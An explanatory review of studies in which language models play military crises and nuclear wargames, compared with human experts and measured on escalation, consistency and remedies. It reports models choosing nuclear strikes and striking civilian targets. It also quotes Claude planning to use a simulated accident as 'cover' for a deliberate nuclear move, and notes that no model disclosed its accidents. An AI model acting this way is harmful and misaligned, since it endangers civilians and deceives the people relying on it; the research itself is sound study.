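The crisis takes place in 2026, when a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait meets a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, each team recommends a response and writes rules of engagement for a new AI weapon that can fire automatically. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused casualties among the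 Chinese crews. The team must now deal with a China that wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

For comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games in every version of the experiment. A single model wrote a six-person team's whole discussion and then the team's decisions. The researchers based the simulated players on the backgrounds of the first 107 human players.

The two moves together offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. But GPT-3.5 was also the most likely of the three to fire at the Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically. Because this count treats every action alike, a model can score well even if the one action on which it differs from people is the one that starts a war.

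All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only to select targets.

When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire. One of the priorities was to avoid escalation, but it came last, so the models may have been following the order of the list by putting American lives first. An officer can't assume that adding "avoid escalation" to a list of aims will make the advice more cautious.

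The simulated discussions were also a poor substitute for real ones. Lamparth and colleagues found that the players agreed with each other to a farcical degree, and that describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. A headquarters that used a model to preview a debate among its own staff could get a false impression of unanimity.

The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' recommendations, but with about 12 teams for each combination, the wargame could easily have missed a moderate effect. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft, by contrast, did respond to news that their adviser was well tested.

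### A nuclear crisis between three models

These early games were short or simple, but a crisis between nuclear powers depends heavily on reputation, bluff and memory. Payne (2026) built a longer game around these three factors in *AI Arms and Influence*. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself.

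The two countries in the game loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has the better nuclear arsenal, while the other has the larger army and a leader described in the prompt as unpredictable and willing to take risks. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next action, announces an intention, and chooses an action, which need not match the announced intention. Both players act at the same time.

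Payne adapted the menu from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. It has eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps and ten nuclear ones. Each has a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but the models received only verbal descriptions. After each turn, the side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points wins the game.

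| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450, the value of a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850, the value of a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000, all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include those games. Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, so a single game moves it by seven points. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

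### What the 95 per cent measures

The most quoted number from this study is 95 per cent, and accounts differ on what it refers to. In one passage, Payne uses it for the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In another, Payne uses it for the share of games with tactical nuclear use.

Both can be true, since each would be 20 of the 21 games. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. So people who apply the figure to nuclear use are repeating a claim made in the paper.

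However, the category is broader than its name. It covers every choice worth 450 or more, including threatening to destroy cities (850) and giving a final warning (950), and a player can do either without firing a weapon. Payne mentions three times when a player made a strategic threat without the full consequences of nuclear war, because nobody had yet crossed the tactical threshold. The share of games in which a player fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 per cent.

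All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war. The models appear to have treated the destruction of cities as the limit, whereas governments since 1945 have avoided any use of nuclear weapons.

### Concessions that no model made

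The models made roughly 650 choices and never chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Choosing at random would have produced a concession about 27 per cent of the time. The models de-escalated only by using less force, and the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. A game ended when one side led by five points or surrendered, when both sides chose all-out war at the same time, or when the allotted turns ran out. It could not end in a negotiated settlement. A model could propose a ceasefire, but it would lose territory that turn if the opponent chose anything higher, and the rules listed no agreement it could gain in return. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether these models would compromise in a crisis that could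 be settled.

The absence of concessions is still meaningful. A symbolic gesture was worth −5 and a return to the start line 0, on a scale that goes up to 1,000, so the gesture would have given up very little extra territory. Models that were willing to mislead their opponents in other ways never tried a small concession, even as a ruse. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

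### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached the tactical nuclear threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

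In one game over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 the most restrained of the three models.

The deadline may be only part of the explanation. Payne notes that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the two changed together. The scenarios with deadlines were also more extreme. In one, the players learned that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that success required taking "decisive nuclear action" first. In another, they learned that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that they had to consider all options.

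In the first-strike scenario, both Gemini and GPT-5.2 reached all-out war by the fifth of 15 possible turns, long before the deadline, which suggests that the scenario's story mattered as well as the deadline. As evidence for the deadline's influence, Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the same scenario during early rounds with no enforced deadline, though the scenario isn't among the nine open-ended games he lists. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effects of the story and the deadline.

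The change also defeated GPT-5.2's opponents, which had come to predict restraint. In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the 19th. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having turned its reputation into a weapon. Yet GPT-5.2 had announced the same nuclear campaign on that turn, although by Payne's description of the turn order, Gemini could see the announcement only afterwards.

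Past restraint was a reliable cue to GPT-5.2's behaviour as long as there was always another turn, but not when time was running out. Human advisers face the same problem when they judge a rival by its record.

### Accidents and threats

Payne's game is unusual in separating accidental escalation from deliberate choices. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the player whose action was replaced was told about the accident, so the opponent saw just the more aggressive action.

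This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected model's instructions prompted it to consider explaining the mistake in a public statement, but no model ever did. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move it was about to make.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this an attribution error, in which people attribute others' actions to character and overlook circumstances. But the opponents had little reason to suspect an accident. When Claude chose an action worth more than 200, it went beyond what it had announced at least 60 per cent of the time, so an unexpected jump by Claude was much more likely to be intentional than accidental. It is more troubling that the models that had the accidents did not explain them. An explanation might not have helped, though, because a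 model that had attacked on purpose could have claimed an accident just as easily.

Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. For actions at or above the tactical threshold, he gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (four of 28) in an appendix.

Payne doesn't say how often players de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear move, so we can conclude from the 25 per cent that opponents usually kept going, but not how much difference the threats made. If players de-escalated a quarter of the time anyway, the nuclear moves had no calming effect, but if they did so only a tenth of the time, the moves worked fairly often.

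### Whom the models attack

An escalation score measures how severe an action is but not who gets hurt. Two air strikes can get the same score even if one hits an airfield and the other hits a power station that supplies a hospital. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions to see which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would choose.

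All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the law of war's requirement to distinguish between civilian and military targets. The rate of breaches ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

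The models' tolerance for civilian harm also grew as a crisis went on. In Drinkall's tests, the average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stops after a few turns may make a model look safer than it is. He does not claim that his results predict the behaviour of models that companies have adapted for military use.

### When caution failed

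In December 2023, George Mason University ran a wargame in which a language model was more cautious than people, and the outcome was worse. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two committees that advised the American government during the same simulated crisis. One was made up of people, and GPT-4 played every member of the other. A team of people played China and responded to each committee separately.

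In one simulated crisis, an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces stopped other ships from helping it. The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 focused on high-level diplomacy and tried to minimize confrontation. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

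A test that scored only escalation would have ranked GPT-4 above the human committee. But the committee succeeded without fighting for the islands. It had concluded that they were indefensible and decided not to authorise force to hold them, and its readiness to take risks elsewhere apparently impressed the China team. A test should therefore record whether a player holds back force separately from whether it appears unwilling to use it.

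This single game can't establish that caution causes invasions. The Americans who played China may have projected their own way of thinking onto it. Jaffer and Jones also acknowledge that the China team was present for some of the human committee's conversations. GPT-4 sometimes ignored questions, and late in the game it did signal that it might escalate. It also proposed useful measures that the people had missed, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid.

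Payne's open-ended games are weaker evidence for the same conclusion than they seem. GPT-5.2 held back and lost every one it played against another model, but the rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so a restrained player was bound to lose territory to an aggressive one.

A model can also be too calm to be useful as a practice opponent. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes another George Mason wargame, held in November 2025. "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model blocked an inspection with armed coast guard ships, cut oil exports and staged media footage, but it stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more rational and measured than the Kremlin. Its instructions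 penalised escalation, which at least partly explains its restraint. Officers who trained against such an opponent could be unprepared for a more reckless one.

Whether restraint works depends on what the other side wants. A government that fears an attack may relax when its rival holds back, but one looking for an opportunity may see the restraint as its chance. A simulation with only one kind of opponent can reward a model for always being cautious or for always being tough. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this by telling some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to keep the status quo.

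A low escalation score doesn't prove good judgement either, because most of these tests record only how much force a model used. To measure overreaction, the designer also has to decide what the opponent intends and what the model can know about that intent. Without this, a failure to respond to a real attack gets the best possible score, as it would for the crew of the USS Stark, who never fired at their attacker.

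### Which models the results describe

GPT-4 was tested in three of these studies and behaved differently in each. It was among the more escalatory models in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, gave mixed results compared with the experts, and was more cautious than people in the George Mason study. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, and they also differed in the roles, available actions and opponents they gave it. The claim that "language models escalate" is therefore too general to be useful. Even Payne simplifies when he cites Lamparth and colleagues as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people, because those models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon.

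Newer models have superseded every model named in this section, including the three in Payne's tournament. He expected this and called for tests that track behaviour across model generations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were not their makers' largest models even when he tested them. Work on the subject continues, for example in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also covers proliferation and arms control.

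An outdated model may still matter to an armed force. Drinkall lists American contracts and approvals that made Claude available for classified work in November 2024 and GPT-4o in January 2025. The list also includes Defense Llama, a planning model that Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3. If a classified network receives updates later than the public does, officers may be taking advice from a model that most other people have stopped using. A buyer therefore needs test results for the exact version on that network, under the instructions it will receive in service, and new tests whenever the version or the instructions change.

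## Finding out why a model escalates, and what reduces it

When a model recommends a nuclear strike in a test, the remedy depends on the cause, which the test may not reveal. If the cause is the model's disposition, an armed force can choose a different model. If it is the text the model learned from, developers would have to change the training. If it is the rules of the simulation, the model might behave well elsewhere, and its users should look hardest at the objectives they give it. Each explanation has defenders, and the existing evidence doesn't settle which is right.

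### Disposition, training text or the game

A disposition is a tendency that a model carries from one situation to another. Payne, who ran the 21 nuclear games, says his three models had distinct personalities. He finds similar ones in an earlier tournament that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray an opponent. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Payne reports, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Claude adapted to each opponent.

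The roles in the nuclear games don't fully explain the differences between the models either. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both played the supposedly unpredictable leader, but Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did. But GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in games with a deadline that neither "restrained" nor "aggressive" describes it well.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to stop a nuclear war after limited use, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes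 it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so the published text that models learn from overstates their resolve. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it.

There is some anecdotal evidence that models repeat what they have read. In Napoleonic wargames run by Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But it is hard to explain why models differ by training text alone, since their developers presumably all used the well-known books on strategy. The text may be one cause of a model's disposition, which later training can strengthen or weaken.

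League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game itself. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

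If the same model played throughout, neither its training nor its disposition alone can explain the change, because both stayed the same. But each set-up had only a few runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. League and Dawson also departed from Payne's design by starting players without set goals and having them write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which of these two changes mattered. But if Red was still writing its own moves when it turned to nuclear weapons in their last set-up, a menu isn't necessary to produce that result.

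Even if League and Dawson are right, their explanation is only partly reassuring. Payne's rule that no game could end in a negotiated settlement is artificial, but governments do want to settle disputes on favourable terms, and a headquarters would probably include that objective in its instructions to a model. An effect that comes from the objective could therefore appear in real use too.

### How much the menu matters

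Two benchmarks, both by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, give some idea of how a list of options affects a model's answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models. The older one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), is built from 400 scenarios, a quarter of them about escalation. The researchers inserted different countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

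When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the more escalatory of the seven models. When Jensen and colleagues added the option of threatening force, Gemini mostly chose that and no longer stood out. A tester who offered only the first two options would have concluded that Gemini favoured force, although it preferred a threat.

The available options don't fully explain escalation, because models differed even when they had the same ones. With three options, the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. The two versions presumably learned from similar text, so it is also hard to attribute this difference to their training data.

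*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, included a more direct check that repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. Models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Two of the researchers then each matched the 40 alternatives, from all subjects, to the closest original options. For 28, at least one researcher picked the option the model had chosen most often in the main test. Of the other 12, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force. In this small sample, the fixed menu kept models from making some conditional offers, but it didn't make peaceful models violent.

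### Asking the same question five times

The main test in this benchmark was much larger. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 75 about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced 380,560 responses.

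A model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear use or to use nuclear weapons. Of the eight models, ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never chose it.

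These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because he counted games and the benchmark counts single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, which is roughly the average length of Payne's games. That still leaves a wide gap, which could come from the rules, the opponent or the memory of earlier turns.

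The differences between models support the idea that each model has its own disposition, but only within one kind of decision. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. A buyer who picks a model for its restraint in one kind of decision can't assume it will be restrained in another.

Each model also gave different answers to the same prompt across runs. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Some differences were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But on 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

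Suppose a model answers "no escalation" three times out of five and "nuclear threat" twice. An officer who asks once has a 40 per cent chance of getting the nuclear threat, along with a fluent argument for it, and will see no sign that the next run might produce an argument for the opposite. This is realistic for DeepSeek, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear ones.

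Asking a model the same question several times helps, but less than one might expect. If a model chose a nuclear option 45 per cent of the time, about one in 20 sets of five answers would still contain no nuclear option. An officer who can keep asking may also stop at the first answer that agrees with the plan already under consideration. A headquarters should therefore decide beforehand how many times to ask, and show the commander all the answers.

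A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose "no escalation" most often, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

One source of variation is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. The researchers set it to 1, a common default, and shuffled the order of the options for every run. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) found that setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely words, isn't enough to get consistent advice.

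Researchers gave five models the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had used with human experts, and asked for free-form advice. A second program scored how much each pair of answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When the researchers tested this method, swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in content. Answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 differed far more than synonyms or rearrangement could explain.

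Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature of the four OpenAI models to zero and worded the same prompt in 20 ways. The advice still varied, and for most models it varied about as much as it did with one prompt at a temperature of 0.2. Two officers are unlikely to word a question identically, so they may get different plans even from a model with no randomness.

The score doesn't measure danger, however. Shrivastava and colleagues give two answers from GPT-4 that scored 0.73. Both begin with diplomacy through the United Nations. One then withdraws a broken-down destroyer, and the other spends $200 million on automated defences and lets crews use flares and sound cannons. The plans differ, but neither is an attack. The nuclear benchmark is stronger evidence of danger because its researchers recorded when answers moved between peace and nuclear threats.

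### Which country the model is advising

In the older benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 recommended force for the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option scenarios. No model did so for China, Russia or India. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the difference to the training data. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds add fine-tuning, the further training that follows, as a likely reason some models escalate more than others. No one has tested either explanation, because the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

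The order changed in the nuclear benchmark. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a country with powerful conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats, and the nuclear benchmark also used newer models. But together the two results rule out a simple rule like "models are hawkish for the West".

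Published doctrine may be part of the reason. In the smaller "None of the above" check, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. That fits Panda and Reddie's argument that models absorb what governments say in public. A competent human adviser would consider a country's doctrine too, so the researchers don't call these differences bias.

The choice of country mattered more than how much pressure the wording applied. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. A test that uses invented countries, as Payne's does, would miss the effect of anything a model associates with real ones.

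### Lower temperature and a prompt about de-escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) looked for remedies that an officer without technical training could use. Using Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, they reran the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation simulation. They ran each version ten times and compared its average escalation score with a baseline of 6.37.

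| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| An instruction to write privately about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to write privately about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six across all nations and runs. The nations still became more hostile over the 14 days, but their score on the last day was 42 per cent lower than without the instruction.

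Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because its developers had trained it less thoroughly to avoid harmful answers. But a small model may be easier to steer than a large one, and ten runs of one scenario are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, a list of presidential priorities that included avoiding escalation made GPT-3.5 fire more often.

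Lowering the temperature also reduces escalation only if escalation is the less likely answer to begin with. If a model is choosing between two one-word answers, "strike" and "wait", setting the temperature to 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of "strike" then falls to about 16 per cent, but a 70 per cent chance rises to about 84. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. In the older CSIS benchmark, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama were among the most escalatory models, and both ran at a temperature of zero.

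The prompts seem to work by steering the model rather than informing it. A summary of research on escalation barely changed the score, but an instruction to write about de-escalation cut it by more than half. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation could have scored very well while giving up everything it wanted.

### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. The model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys its rival, Beta, and wins the game at once. The instructions tell the model that its leaders expect it to win and don't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused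 to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

He ran nine models 30 times in each language and situation. Alpha was either losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it would win without launching. The table gives the share of runs in which the model launched.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% |
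| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The reductions for Claude and Gemini Pro are large, but Japanese hardly changed the launch rates of five of the nine models, four of which launched almost every time in any language. French and Portuguese each raised Gemini Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent when it was already winning. Changing the language is therefore not a general safety measure.

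Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese picks up this way of thinking. Claude Sonnet's answers fit the idea. When Alpha was winning, 80 per cent of the Japanese answers used words about morality, human cost or excessive force, compared with 43 per cent of the English ones. In English, the model launched in one of the 13 answers that used such words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. The words may have influenced the decision, or the model may have produced them to justify a decision it was already likely to make.

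To separate the effects of prompt language and reasoning language, Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in either English or Japanese. With an English prompt and Alpha winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning matters most.

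The comparison overstates how much reasoning in Japanese would help in practice. Without any instruction about reasoning, the English prompt produced launches in only 40 per cent of runs, and adding an instruction to reason in English more than doubled that rate. An officer who added "reason in Japanese" to an ordinary English prompt would therefore have reduced launches only from 40 to 37 per cent. The instruction to reason in English had no strategic content, but adding it changed the launch rate almost as much as switching the reasoning language did.

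The rules also help explain why some models nearly always launched. GPT-5.2 wrote in one answer that the game had no penalty for launching. Under those rules, it had found the winning move, as instructed, and League and Dawson's explanation fits its behaviour well.

### Better judgment or just less force

A remedy improves judgment if the model uses less force when the evidence of an attack is weak and still responds when the evidence is strong. Suppose a model faces 100 crises in which no attack is coming and 100 in which one is, and recommends force in 40 of the first group and 90 of the second. A prompt that changes these figures to 15 and 85 makes the model better at telling the cases apart. A prompt that changes them to 15 and 35 mostly raises the model's threshold for force, and the model misses 55 more attacks. A simple escalation score would still rank the second prompt higher, because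 the model recommends force less often overall.

Elbaum and Panter's experiment can't distinguish the two, since they used only the peaceful scenario. Touchent's is more informative because he varied how much Alpha needed to launch. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet stopped launching when Alpha was already winning but kept most of its launches when Alpha was losing, which looks like a judgment about whether launching was necessary. But Claude Opus launched much less often in Japanese even when Alpha was losing. That is wiser if a country should accept defeat rather than destroy a defenceless rival, and many people would say it should. None of the situations included a possible nuclear attack on Alpha, so they don't show whether using Japanese would make a model slower to recognise one.

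A remedy should also work on crises its designers didn't use to develop it. Until someone checks this, a buyer should treat the 57 per cent reduction as a result for Mistral-7B in one game, and using Japanese as a test of how easily a model's answer changes.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose to test one fixed version of a model in one scenario, varying only the two things they had changed together. The player would set its own goals in half of the runs, and the game would set them in the other half. Within each half, some players would write their moves and others would choose from a menu. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs.

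With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, researchers would usually detect a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 per cent, but could easily miss one from 20 to 25. If nuclear use rose whenever the game set the goal, with or without a menu, that goal would be the main cause. If it rose only with a menu, the results of earlier studies would partly reflect the lists of options they gave the models. Frequent nuclear use in all four combinations would suggest that the cause was the model or the scenario.

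The goal needs at least two versions, such as "settle the dispute on your terms" and "settle the dispute without a war". Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of having an aggressive one. The menu should include a negotiated settlement that both sides can gain from, and some runs should contain a real attack.

Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much the results depend on a model's disposition. League and Dawson plan this comparison as a later, more expensive study, but it would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because commercial models differ in many ways besides their training text. To test that explanation, researchers would have to train one copy of an open model on additional writing about settlements and restraint and another copy on the same amount of writing about coercion, then run both through the same crises.

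## Designing a system that can de-escalate

A prompt or a setting can make a model choose less force, but a confrontation ends only when the other side eases off too. To help end one, a system has to notice when the other side is easing off, tell a sincere move from a feint, choose a milder action of its own, make the other side understand that action, and keep to it when provoked. Engineers have mostly built military software for the opposite job of finding threats and responding to them.

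### Noticing that the other side is easing off

Warning systems report when something appears, but de-escalation often involves an absence, such as patrols that don't fly or ships that stay in port. To notice it, a system needs a record of normal activity. If a neighbour usually flies 20 patrols a day along a border and flies eight today, software can detect the drop only if it keeps a daily count. It then has to rule out other explanations, such as fog, a public holiday or a blind spot in its own radar.

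A lack of activity can also be a sign of danger. A squadron that has stopped transmitting may have gone home, or it may be keeping radio silence before an attack, as the Japanese fleet did before Pearl Harbor. The system needs data on how often each happens, but peaceful examples are hard to collect because people seldom investigate a crisis that fades away. Panda and Reddie argue that the texts language models learn from have a similar gap.

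Old alarms can also keep a system from de-escalating. If the software never lets a cue expire, a radar lock from the morning still counts against a ship that has been sailing home all afternoon. A designer could make the weight of each cue halve every ten minutes, so that an hour-old lock counts for less than 2 per cent of a fresh one. The designer would have to choose the rate carefully, because an enemy could wait for the alarm to fade.

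### Telling a sincere move from a feint

An attacker gains by looking harmless, so friendly behaviour alone is weak evidence of peaceful intent. A costly signal is better evidence because a party with the opposite intent would be unwilling to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying for an action up front, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a threat or commitment that would lose them support at home if they didn't follow through. Leaders can signal restraint in the same two ways, by scrapping launchers to sink a cost or by announcing a withdrawal on television to tie their hands.

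In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses the idea of costly signals to explain reassurance, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it doesn't plan to attack. He argues that a reassuring gesture must be small enough for a peaceful state to risk and large enough that an aggressive state wouldn't make it as a trick. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have needed those tanks.

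A gesture is good evidence of peaceful intent only if an attacker would lose more by making it than a peaceful captain would. Suppose calm is worth 10 to a peaceful captain, and catching a defender off guard is worth 30 to an attacker. If a gesture sets both back by the same amount, the attacker will accept any loss that the peaceful captain would. Sailing out of missile range uses some of the peaceful captain's fuel and time, but an attacker who does it has to give up the attack. Neither of them loses much by switching off a radar, because the crew can switch it on again in seconds.

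To use this reasoning, a machine needs data on what the other side gives up or risks with each act. Radar can measure a turn, but it can't show what the captain gave up by turning. A language model can process the text of the president's announcement, but it can only estimate how angry voters would be if he broke his word. Past cases are uncertain evidence too, because a feint that the attacker never followed up looks just like a sincere withdrawal.

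### Recognising surrender

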